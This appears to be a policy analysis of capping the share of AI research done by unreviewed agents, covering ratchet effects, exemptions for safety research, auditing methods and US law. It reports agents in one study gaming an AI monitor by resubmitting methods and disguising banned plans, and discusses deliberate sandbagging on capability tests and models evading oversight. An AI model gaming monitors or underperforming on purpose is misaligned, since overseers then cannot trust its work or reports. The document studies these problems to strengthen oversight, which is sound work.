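### How a constant cap works as agents improve

AI Futures Project objects that a limit set at a constant percentage of compute gains most of its extra time early, when time is least useful. Whether the objection applies to a cap on autonomy depends on how the cap is measured. A fixed limit on compute slows research from the first day, while a share cap has no effect until agents could do more than it allows. The table uses Kwa's formula to estimate how long three invented stages of progress would take at a lab with a 50% cap on human-equivalent hours, constant staff and compute, and no review of the agents'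 work.

| Labour with agents but no cap, as a multiple of human labour | Length without a cap | Length with a 50% cap | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35 | 12 months | 12 months | None |
| 4 | 6 months | 9 months | 3 months |
| 100 | 2 months | 17 months | 15 months |

A compute limit that made all progress six times slower would delay the same stages by 60, 30 and 10 months. That is far more delay in total than the share cap would cause, but most of it would come early. Most of the share cap's delay would come in the last stage, where AI Futures Project thinks extra time matters most.

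A cap on hours worked would not have this effect, because it gets weaker as agents improve.

Slowing down early also has some value. AI Futures Project acknowledges that if a company cannot protect its models from theft or copying, spending more time at lower capability levels limits what competitors can take.

### A share cap as an intensity target

A share cap limits unreviewed work in the same way that intensity targets, long used in climate policy, limit emissions. An intensity target restricts emissions per unit of economic output, while an absolute cap restricts total emissions. China promised to cut its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of GDP by 40% to 45% between 2005 and 2020. It met the target, but its total emissions rose considerably because the economy grew faster than the intensity fell. Under a share cap, the total amount of unreviewed work could likewise rise if the total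 amount of research grows.

Ellerman and Sue Wing, in *Absolute versus Intensity-Based Emission Caps* (2003), explain that an absolute cap and an intensity target can have identical effects when the government knows future output. Their effects differ when growth is unexpected. If the economy grows faster than expected, an absolute cap becomes harder to meet, while an intensity target allows more emissions. This flexibility can be an advantage in climate policy, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same harm in a boom as in a recession, but cutting it may cost more in a boom.

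The argument is much weaker for AI research. A lab's output may grow because its agents have become more capable, and more capable agents could also do more harm in each unreviewed hour. The limit would then loosen as the work became more dangerous.

To keep the amount of unreviewed work constant, a regulator would have to lower the cap as fast as total research grew. If research tripled every year, a 20% cap would have to fall to about 7% after one year and 2% after two. It would be simpler to set both a share cap and an absolute limit, and hold the lab to whichever is stricter at the time.

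An intensity target also works as a subsidy for output. A power company with a limit on emissions per unit of electricity can comply by generating more clean power without burning any less coal. Under a 25% cap, a lab can add one more unreviewed contribution for every three reviewed ones it adds, even if nobody needs the reviewed ones.

### When to tighten and when to loosen

The main reason to tighten a cap is that models have become more capable, and the main reason to loosen it is stronger evidence that the agents' work is sound. Either change needs a trigger, evidence that the trigger has occurred, and someone to decide.

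Existing proposals contain parts of such a rule. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report, says that Amodei compares his waiting period, which regulators could extend, to the control rods that slow a nuclear reaction. Common Dreams reports that he also wants companies to meet mandatory safety thresholds before they advance their models. AI Futures Project would adjust its compute floors to the measured capabilities of companies' models, and would relax its risk ceiling if China sped up. The table adapts these ideas to a share cap.

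| Change | Trigger | Evidence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighten | A new model scores a set number of points higher than the best model at the last revision | Independent tests of all models, including unreleased ones | An agency such as CAISI, using a published formula |
| Tighten | An agent causes a serious incident, or people find a serious fault in work already in use | Incident reports and agents' logs | The agency, within days |
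| Loosen | Unreviewed work proves about as reliable as reviewed work | Random checks of the current model's work | The agency, with published reasons |
| Loosen | A foreign rival is about to take the lead | Intelligence assessments | Elected leaders |

Elected leaders would have to make the decision about foreign rivals because it means accepting more of one national danger to reduce another. Fist and colleagues argue more generally that only democratically accountable leaders have the legitimacy to coordinate large shifts of industry resources. CAISI would advise these leaders, and it would have staff inside AI companies and a budget of at least $84 million a year.

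Two bills in the US Congress could supply some of the evidence. According to Fist and colleagues, the FRONTIER Act would require companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report when an internal model shows, unprompted, that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research.

Tightening the cap should be quick, because a company may be unable to undo the effects of a fault that reaches a trained model. Loosening it has to be slower, because the evidence takes time to collect. If people check randomly chosen unreviewed contributions and find no serious faults, they need about 3,000 checks to be 95% confident that fewer than one contribution in a thousand contains a serious fault they could have noticed. At two hours each, these checks would occupy all the reviewers in the example lab for three weeks.

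The checks would have to start again with each new model, because it may make different mistakes. If a lab replaced its models faster than people could collect the evidence, the cap would never loosen. The lab could solve this by using each model for longer, which would also slow the cycle.

Anthropic's threshold for accelerating progress shows why a company should not judge whether it has reached its own trigger. In August the company judged that it was below the threshold, but METR thought it might already have crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) did agree that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as finding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Ajeya Cotra, who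 works at METR, concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

An agency could confidentially review the evidence that Anthropic redacted. It would still need a rule for when experts disagree, such as tightening the cap whenever the upper end of a credible range crosses the threshold.

Agreeing on the triggers before anyone meets them would help. Fist and colleagues note that people who disagree about slowing AI research often disagree about how much automation is possible, so sceptics about automation might accept a strict rule that applies only if progress accelerates.

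### The ratchet effect

If good performance leads to a tougher target, people have a reason to perform less well. Soviet factory managers produced less than they could because they knew that if they exceeded this year's target, planners would raise next year's. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and Martin Weitzman analysed it in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980).

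In Weitzman's model, a firm earns a bonus b for each unit by which it beats its target, and the planner then raises the next target by a fraction λ of the excess. An extra unit earns the bonus once but makes later targets harder to beat. If r is the interest rate per period, the unit is really worth only

b × r / (r + λ)

With λ at 30% and an interest rate of 5% per period, the firm keeps 14% of the bonus.

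Suppose a lab under a 50% cap has enough reviewers to bring its autonomous share down to 30%. If the agency then lowers the cap by 30% of the 20-point gap, the next cap is 44%. The lab has lost part of its allowance because it was more careful than the law required, so next time it may assign some reviewers to other work and stay just below the limit.

Frequent revision gives a lab more reason to hold back. At an interest rate of 20% a year, the firm in Weitzman's model keeps 40% of the bonus if the planner revises the target once a year, but only about 14% if the planner revises it every quarter. However, a lab that expects the race to build powerful AI to end within a year or two may care little about later caps and so have less reason to hold back.

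AI Futures Project warns that companies might also make their models deliberately underperform on capability tests if high scores led to stricter limits. It thinks testers could probably detect this by training a model further on research tasks to reveal hidden ability, and by having AI auditors look for signs that the company had trained it to underperform.

An agency could weaken the ratchet by publishing a schedule of caps in advance, or by tying the cap to the most capable model in the industry instead of each lab's own results. Tying it to the most capable model is probably better, because a schedule fixed years ahead would respond badly to surprises. Loosening a lab's cap in return for good audit results would have the opposite effect to a ratchet, because the lab would be allowed more autonomous research if it reviewed well.

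### Starting with a mild limit

AI Futures Project would start its safety floor at 5% of compute and raise it to 25% once the rules worked. A cap could also be phased in, but it would start high and be lowered. For the lab in the review example, the regulator could first require only reports, then introduce a 60% cap, which the lab already meets. It could lower the cap to 50% and eventually 25% once independent auditors calculated nearly the same share from the same records. Meeting the 50% cap requires 1,000 extra review hours a week, and meeting the 25% cap requires another 2,500. Phasing in the cap would let the regulator find mistakes in the counting rules before they held back much of the lab's research.

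Anthropic has taken a similar approach to its waiting period, which starts at 14 days. It has also delayed training its next model, and The Straits Times reports that the company will extend this delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. But *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date and that the company alone decides when the work is good enough. Regulators would learn more from a pilot that outsiders could check.

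AI Futures Project is confident that strict limits would be good around the Automated Coder stage, when AI can do all of a company's software engineering. Its members' median estimates for when that stage will arrive range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether strict limits would be good today, but they all support starting pilots immediately.

Strict limits before that stage would mostly delay it, and would add less time to the period after it. But a government that waits to impose strict limits may change its mind. AI may also pass more dangerous milestones while people are still arguing about whether it has reached this one. Mild early limits would set a precedent and teach the agency how to run strict ones.

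### Research forgone

A cap that slows AI research also delays its benefits, which Fist and colleagues say include faster economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases. In the review example, a lab that met the 25% cap by cutting output would lose 2,333 agent contributions a week. It would presumably drop the least useful ones first, so progress should slow by less than the 58% fall in the agents' output suggests.

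The lab could also move the freed staff and compute to other work. Fist and colleagues suggest specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Medicine might gain more from such systems than from a slightly earlier frontier model. Fist and colleagues also argue that a serious accident could lead to much cruder laws, such as a ban on new AI data centres, which would hold back useful applications as well as research.

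None of this proves that a cap is worth the slower research. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues write that they are not certain the benefits of slowing down outweigh the downsides, especially if governments regulate badly. A cap that later turned out to be unnecessary would have delayed real discoveries, and nobody could say exactly which ones.

### Losing ground to uncapped rivals

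A company that adopts a cap when its competitors don't risks falling behind. Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to the blog Tech Trenches. The blog also reports that, according to Amodei, Anthropic probably lost a significant part of its several-month lead by holding back Mythos from February to June.

Amodei replies that other companies copy good practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few such conversations. Companies seem more likely to copy practices that require little sacrifice than a cap that could halve their agents' output. A law that covered every US developer would remove most of the disadvantage within the US.

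A US cap would not cover China. AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months in capability. A US slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies make much of their progress by training on the outputs of American models and using American algorithms. The group therefore thinks China would need about a year to catch up even if the United States stopped completely.

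These estimates imply that China, on its own, would advance at between a third and two thirds of the current American pace. A cap that made American progress 1.5 times slower would leave it at about two thirds of its current pace, so the United States would keep its lead or see it shrink only slowly. A cap that made progress 2.5 times slower would leave it at 40%, and China could overtake the United States if its own pace were near the top of that range. The estimates are rough, and China might develop better methods.

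Security could matter more than speed for keeping the US lead over China. AI Futures Project says that US companies are far from being able to keep out a major state's spies, so China could obtain a powerful model soon after an American company built it. If US companies improved their security while they slowed down, their lead might even grow.

The United States could also speed up again if China came close to taking the lead, and an agency could write this into the cap from the start. This would make the cap easier to accept, but it would give American companies a reason to exaggerate Chinese progress. The government would need its own evidence, and Fist and colleagues recommend that US intelligence agencies improve their analysis of foreign AI development.

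## Exempting safety and alignment research

A cap would also hold back research meant to make AI safer, since agents can do that work too. A regulator could exempt safety research and let agents do it without review, while the cap limits everything else. But much safety research also makes AI more capable, and mistakes in it may be unusually dangerous.

### Why safety research might need an exemption

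The main argument for an exemption is that safety research has to keep up with capabilities. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic asked how alignment can keep pace when AI models already help to build their successors. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, their account of Anthropic's weak-supervisor project, Wen, Qiu and colleagues write that they have far more promising research directions than researchers to pursue them.

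A cap without an exemption could make this shortage worse, because a lab could choose which work to give up. Suppose a lab does 100 units of research, counted in human-equivalent hours. Agents do 40 units without review, split evenly between capabilities and safety, and people do or review the other 60. Under a 30% cap, the lab could do only about 26 units of unreviewed work alongside those 60. It could comply without giving up any capabilities research by cutting its agents' safety research from 20 units to about 6.

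An exemption would remove that temptation. It would also suit IFP, which argues that solving safety problems could allow automated research to continue.

### An experiment in automated alignment

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how well agents can do such research. Anthropic also published the study under a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small, openly available models.

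| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a correct answer to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that the user has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure |
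| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Changes what it writes according to a person's demographic group |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, four agents first surveyed earlier research. Five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each chose a training method, described it in a short paper, trained a model for about 30 minutes, submitted it for scoring and started again. An AI monitor read the code before each run and rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.

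A method's score on a test was the fraction of the gap to a perfect score that it closed, so raising a model from 60% to 80% counted as one half. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five tests with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if even one test showed no improvement. They also disqualified methods that made a model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

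The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. For each failure, the top method also beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. They had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and could spend up to eight hours developing an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

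Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers had to submit their ideas without testing them, while the agents could see how a method performed and try again. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck probably inflates it. Researchers at frontier labs, with more time and resources, might have had stronger ideas. The experiment does show that agents can search through many methods cheaply, at about $4 an hour in AI use, compared with $150 an hour for the human researchers.

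In a smaller test that was closer to what a cap would regulate, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had already received some alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on simulated audits covering the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. An exemption would allow a lab to train its next model on data like this without anyone having read it.

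### Why safety research might need more review

Chen and colleagues chose failures that existing tests can measure. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute say that much alignment research has no such tests. They argue that automated alignment research could lead a lab to believe a dangerous model is safe, even if no agent attempts sabotage.

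Their argument starts from the fact that a lab can't safely test whether a powerful model is dangerous by letting it act freely. The lab has to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and people are often bad at judging what that evidence implies. Agents that learn from human approval learn to produce work that looks right to people, so their remaining mistakes tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. Agents also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it.

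Mistakes in capabilities research are easier to discover than mistakes in alignment research, because the new model usually scores worse than expected. A mistake in alignment research may be discovered only after a company has deployed a dangerous model.

Combining test results can also mislead if the tests share a flaw. If five tests each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model and fail independently, the chance that all five miss it is about 0.03%. But if there is a 10% chance that a shared flaw makes them all miss it, the overall chance is about 10%. Shared flaws are more likely when all the agents run on the same model. In the kind of plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of agents also helps judge whether the next is safe, so one wrong judgement could let a dangerous model help assess its successor.

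This is a good reason to review some safety research more strictly than capabilities research. But review would only partly solve the problem, because the same argument implies that people will miss many of the mistakes.

Chen and colleagues, citing Bowkis and colleagues, argue that work is safer to automate when tests can measure it. Agents can still game the tests, however. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods in their study, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In eight, an agent tried to disguise a banned plan from the AI reviewer. None of the 39 was among the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as the best. But the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, powered both the agents and the check that confirmed the cheating, and Chen and colleagues note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

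Much of the benefit of automated safety research doesn't depend on an exemption. A lab could let agents search freely and have people study the methods it decides to adopt. At two hours each, people would need only 20 hours to read one winning method for each of the ten failures, compared with about 3,200 hours to read all 1,601 methods. If the rule treated each search as a single task, having people review the winning method would keep the whole search from counting as autonomous. People would still have to sample the rejected methods to check whether the agents had discarded good ones.

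### How much capabilities research an exemption lets through

An exemption also has to deal with research that advances both safety and capabilities. AI Futures Project thinks most research will probably do both. In the example lab, agents do 40 of 100 units without review, and the lab labels 20 of those as safety. Excluding those 20 units from both the numerator and the denominator gives 20/80, or 25%, so the lab meets a 30% cap. But even if everyone labels the work honestly, 6 of the 20 exempt units could also advance capabilities. Adding those 6 back gives 26/86, or just over 30%, which exceeds the cap.

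If E is the amount of exempt work and k is the fraction of it that also advances capabilities, the true share is

(A − E + kE) / (T − E + kE)

The safety research assumption in AI Futures Project's model of the compute floors implies that k is one fifth (5% out of 25%), which would put the example lab at 24/84, or 29%. The assumption could easily be wrong, and an error of ten percentage points would change whether the example lab complies.

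The gap between the reported and true shares also widens as exempt work grows. If the agents' safety research increased tenfold to 200 units, the reported share would still be 25%. With k at 30%, the true share would be 80/140, or 57%.

The rule should leave human safety research in the denominator. Suppose 10 of the 60 units that people do or review are also safety research. If the rule removed those as well, the reported share would rise from 25% to 29% (20/70). The lab could then lower its reported share by moving people from safety to capabilities research.

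### Four ways to write the rule

Suppose each version of the rule sets a 30% cap, at least for capabilities.

The simplest version has no exemption, so nobody has to decide what counts as safety research. The example lab's share is 40%, and people would have to review another 10 units to bring it to 30%. AI Futures Project would drop the safety exemption in its nine-month rule if the exemption made the rule too complicated or too easy to game. Without an exemption, the lab might cut safety research to stay under the cap, so the regulator could also require a minimum amount of it.

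A second version exempts whatever the lab labels as safety research. Anthropic's 14-day wait, for example, exempts alignment, security and other safety work, according to the blog Tech Trenches. A research team can easily follow a rule based on a project's aim, because the team knows why it started the project. But outsiders can't observe an aim, and one experiment may have several.

The blog Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which work is exempt. Amodei says an evaluator could judge this, but according to the blog, he doesn't say that anyone will check compliance or record which jobs used the new model. A permanent exemption would need at least such a record and someone independent to examine it. Embedded evaluators might not see enough to do this. Mowshowitz writes in thezvi that labs are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual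 property. A wrong label matters less during a two-week wait than under a permanent cap, where the lab could keep using the label indefinitely.

A third version exempts safety research only if the lab publishes it. AI Futures Project proposed this condition for its safety compute floor so that auditors would not have to judge what the research is for, and the same reasoning could apply to a cap. A company would have little reason to use the exemption for capabilities research, because it would pay all the costs but share the benefits with its competitors.

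The group admits that publication could make the research less useful. If a company had to publish all its code, it might keep its newest algorithms out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them. Researchers would then study systems that differ from the ones the company uses. As a compromise, the group would require companies to publish all results and most code, but let them withhold approved items, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask independent auditors to approve further redactions. The auditors would see the complete records and make sure companies published any progress on capabilities.

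Suppose the example lab publishes 8 of its 20 units of unreviewed safety research. Its share is then 32/92, or 35%, and it would have to publish about 14 units to meet the cap without more review. Publication limits what one company gains from mislabelled research, but it could speed up the whole field by giving every competitor the same advance. It also doesn't guarantee that anyone reads the work before the lab uses it.

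AI Futures Project considers another arrangement competitive with publication. The company would keep the research internal, and auditors would confirm that it was safety research and estimate how much the company would gain from using any capabilities insights it produced. Under a share cap, this estimate could supply the value of k. It would be hard to make, but it would at least prevent the company from treating all its exempt work as pure safety research.

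A fourth version gives safety research its own, higher cap. No published proposal appears to include such a cap. The example lab would comply with a 70% cap on safety research and a 30% cap on capabilities research, because 20 of its 30 units of safety research (67%) and 20 of its 70 units of capabilities research (29%) are unreviewed.

| Rule | Example lab's autonomous share | Result | Limit on unreviewed safety research |
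|---|---|---|---|
| No exemption | 40% | In breach | Counts towards the 30% cap |
| Exemption by label | 25% | Complies | None |
| Exemption for published work | 35% | In breach | None on published work |
| Separate 70% cap for safety | 67% for safety, 29% for capabilities | Complies | 2.3 units for each unit of human or reviewed safety research |

A separate cap keeps people involved as safety research grows. If the lab wanted its agents to do 200 units of safety research without review, people would have to do or review about 86 units, compared with 10 now. The cap also limits how much capabilities research agents can do under the safety exemption. With 10 units of human or reviewed safety research, agents can do at most about 23 units without review. If 30% of that also advanced capabilities, the true share of capabilities research done without review would be about 35%, compared with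 57% in the example where exempt work grew without limit.

The separate cap is the best of the four options because it allows more automation of safety research but still limits it. However, it depends on how research is labeled, and it would let agents do 70% of safety research without review, whatever that research was for. The rule would therefore also have to require human review of any evidence a lab uses to decide whether a model is safe.

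### Hard cases

Training from human feedback is hard to classify because it makes models both safer and more useful. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, 95% of the methods against power seeking relied on preferences between answers, although the agents mostly generated the answers from the model itself. Companies use the same technique to make models more helpful to paying customers, so exempting it would cover a lot of ordinary product development.

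A better test would be how the training affects a model's capabilities. Chen and colleagues disqualified methods that made models significantly less capable. A regulator could also deny the exemption to methods that made them significantly more capable. This would catch immediate gains but miss an insight that only helped a later model.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, can also serve more than one purpose. To defend against jailbreaks, the agents combined safety training with edits to the internal feature that controls whether a model refuses a request. Strengthening that feature can make a model safer, but weakening it can make the model comply with harmful requests. Other interpretability findings might help developers build more efficient models. Much of this research can use openly available models, as in the experiment, so publishing the results should have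 relatively few drawbacks. Publishing studies of a company's newest model would have more, because the results might reveal how that model works.

Evaluation tools built for safety research can also be used to train models. Chen and colleagues had agents train models to do well on tests of deception and other failures. A company could likewise use a test of dangerous research ability to train a model to be better at that research. A faulty test can also mislead everyone who relies on it. When agents in the study optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. A lab needs far fewer tests than experiments, so people should review every test that affects whether a model is released or used to do research.

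Security work is poorly suited to publication because publishing an unfixed weakness helps attackers. Reviewing all of it could also be slow. The Straits Times reports more than 18,000 security fixes from Anthropic's six-week training delay. If agents had made all of them and each took two hours to review, the reviews would have occupied about 150 people for the full six weeks. But an agent that can fix a weakness may also be able to exploit it or create a new one. A lab could let agents find weaknesses and make minor repairs without review, but have people check any change to access controls, monitoring software or the systems that store its models.

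## Checking and enforcing a cap

A regulator has to rely almost entirely on evidence from the company it regulates. When an agent builds a training-data filter, for example, its log shows what it did, the code history shows whether anyone approved the change, and the computing cluster's records show how much compute the tests used. The company then labels the work as autonomous or reviewed and reports the percentage that was autonomous. An auditor needs to be able to trace that percentage back to individual pieces of work.

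### Which records support which measure

| Evidence | Total it can support | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agent logs | Agent-hours and the agents' tasks | Whether a person read the result |
| Code history | Completed tasks, if each accepted change counts as one | Research that involves no code |
| Cluster records | R&D compute | Who designed an experiment |
| Staff time records | People's working hours | What people did in those hours |
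| Staff interviews | Consequential decisions | Routine work that nobody remembers |
| Whistleblowers | None | Anything outside their own team |

No system records human-equivalent hours. An auditor would have to use the agent logs, code history and work tickets to list the tasks, then apply the agency's standard time to each. A cap on human-equivalent hours would therefore be harder to check than a cap on compute or hours worked, although it limits unreviewed work better.

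Interviews are a poor way to estimate percentages. METR reviewed a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. Interviews are more useful for checking a particular record. If the code history lists a researcher as the reviewer of the filter, an auditor can ask her what she looked at and what she would have rejected.

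Whistleblowers can reveal that records are false or incomplete. AI Futures Project thinks that interviewing potential whistleblowers and protecting them legally might be enough to verify compute floors if the penalties were harsh. A share cap is harder to verify this way. Moving a large part of a company's compute from customers to research would probably involve many people, but a researcher who skips a review may be the only one who knows. Even an honest employee may not know the company's total share.

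A company could also alter its logs before an audit. The regulator could detect this if the company had sent it a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's logs, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file but does not reveal what the file contains. The fingerprint would not show that the original logs were complete, so the rule should count agents' work as autonomous if the company has no record of a review. That way, a missing record would never lower the share.

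Better tools for checking a cap may come later. Fist and colleagues want CAISI to lead a consortium with industry to develop verification technology and coordinate building a fully verifiable data centre. AI Futures Project suggests that AI systems could do some of the auditing, because a company can erase their memory of confidential material afterwards. People would still need to check the AI systems' judgements.

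### When a model rates the work

A large lab has too many tasks for people to classify them all, so a model would probably do most of the classifying. Suppose a lab has 1,000 tasks, of which 200 are autonomous and 800 are reviewed, and the model labels 90% of each kind correctly. It labels 180 of the autonomous tasks correctly, but also labels 80 of the reviewed tasks as autonomous. The reported share is therefore 260 out of 1,000, or 26%, and the lab appears to break a 25% cap even though its true share is 20%.

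The errors don't cancel out, because there are four times as many reviewed tasks as autonomous ones to misclassify. When the autonomous share is high, the errors make it look lower than it is. If 80% of the work is autonomous, the same model gives a figure of 74%, so a lab in breach of a 75% cap appears to comply.

If the auditor knows the model's error rates, a standard formula corrects the share. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

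true share = (reported share − f) / (d − f)

Here d is the fraction of autonomous work that the model correctly identifies, and f is the fraction of reviewed work that it wrongly labels as autonomous. In the example, (26% − 10%) / (90% − 10%) gives 20%.

A random sample adds further uncertainty. If the 1,000 tasks are a sample from a much larger number, the margin of error on a reported share s is

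1.96 × √(s × (1 − s) / n)

With s at 26% and n at 1,000, the margin of error is about plus or minus 2.7 percentage points at the 95% level. The correction divides by 0.8, which widens the margin to about 3.4 points, so the true share lies between roughly 16.6% and 23.4%. This lab complies with a 25% cap only if the error rates are right. If the model wrongly labels 15% of reviewed tasks as autonomous, instead of 10%, the corrected share falls to about 15%, and if it wrongly labels 5%, the share rises to about 25%.

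The error rates can also change whenever the lab adopts a new agent or a new way of recording reviews, so an auditor should measure them on the lab's current work. The simplest method is to have the model label every task and have people recheck a random 400. In a typical sample from the example lab, the model would wrongly label 32 reviewed tasks as autonomous and miss 8 autonomous ones, an overcount of 24 tasks, or 6% of the sample. Subtracting 6 points from the reported 26% gives 20%, with a margin of about 3 points. Having people check 400 random tasks without using the model would give a margin of about 4 points.

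### A workable margin

With this method, a regulator could set the cap at 25% but find a lab in breach only if the corrected share is above 28%. A lab whose true share is exactly 25% would then have about a 3% chance of a wrongful finding in each audit, and a lab at 31% would have about a 97% chance of being found in breach. With four audits a year, the lab at 25% would have a one in ten chance of at least one wrongful finding. A first result above 28% should therefore lead to a second, larger sample before any penalty.

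The margin covers only chance error, not mistakes by the people who recheck the tasks. They may be misled, for instance, by reviewers who claim to have read code that they only skimmed. The comprehension audits described earlier test for this, but they take far longer per task.

For a cap on human-equivalent hours, the auditor should make a task's chance of selection proportional to its hours. A forty-hour task would then be forty times as likely to be selected as a one-hour task, and the same calculations would apply. If every task were equally likely to be selected, a few very long tasks could swing the result.

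Companies should report the estimate and its margin, since saying only that they are below the limit can hide how close they are. In August, the public version of an Anthropic document said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. The two versions were consistent, but readers of the public one could not tell how close the company was to its threshold.

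### What embedded evaluators can see

Since October 2026, six METR employees have worked as embedded evaluators at Anthropic. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR had less access for its earlier study of the pace of progress at Anthropic. Lorica notes that it did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models for that study.

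Anthropic employees may speak to the evaluators as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about its architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but that it generally tries to share such details when there is a strong enough reason.

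This access would probably be enough to check a cap on tasks or hours, because an evaluator can find out whether anyone read the code a model wrote without knowing the model's architecture. Customer data could matter more for a cap based on all of a company's compute, because someone has to confirm that computers labelled as serving customers aren't running research agents. AI Futures Project suggests that auditors could measure compute directly, for example with devices that monitor a data centre's network traffic. Such devices could expose customers' data unless they included technical protections.

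Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it conceals. In the study of its pace, however, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. In a post quoted by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish accepted that those redactions made METR's work harder to check.

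Anthropic's reason for withholding details is that they could help other developers. That reason is weaker for a share cap, because competitors could learn little from a percentage about how to train a better model. The logs used to calculate the percentage are much more sensitive. Evaluators could show the logs to a regulator in confidence, and publish the share, the margin of error, the number of tasks checked and a list of any records the company withheld.

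METR's arrangement with Anthropic is the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. That approval requirement would not work for a cap, since Anthropic could block publication of a finding that it had exceeded the limit.

METR's independence also has limits. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but that AI companies give it free access to their models, which it also uses for research and engineering. CNA reports that experts worry about Anthropic and OpenAI choosing their own evaluators. A company could decline to invite back an evaluator that found it in breach, so under a legal cap, an agency should assign the auditors. One option is private auditors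 certified by the government, which AI Futures Project compares to the organisations that inspect ships.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says six people cannot audit a frontier lab. He points out that large banks, which Anthropic uses as a comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners. In his experience, small audit teams find real problems in the areas they reach and miss the rest.

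Krell is probably right about a general search for danger, but estimating a share requires much less work. The margin of error depends on how many tasks auditors check and hardly at all on how many the lab completes. If each of the 400 checks takes an hour, they use about 13% of six people's working time in a quarter. This works only if the auditors choose the tasks at random and the lab lists every task.

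### What existing laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest among US laws to regulating how companies use AI internally. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risks from the internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Companies must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of these risks, by default every three months.

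SB 53 could make a voluntary cap enforceable, though it neither limits automation nor lets an agency set a limit. If a company wrote a 25% cap into its framework and then exceeded it, California's attorney general could seek a penalty for failing to follow the framework. The company could avoid this by changing the framework first, as long as it published the change and its reasons.

The law also gives special protection to employees who report certain dangers or violations, but only if they are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. A researcher without that responsibility who notices that her team has stopped reading agents' code might have to rely on more general employment law. A cap would work better if the special protection covered anyone who does or reviews AI research.

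New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows the Californian law. It relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports, and it does not cap the share of research that is automated either.

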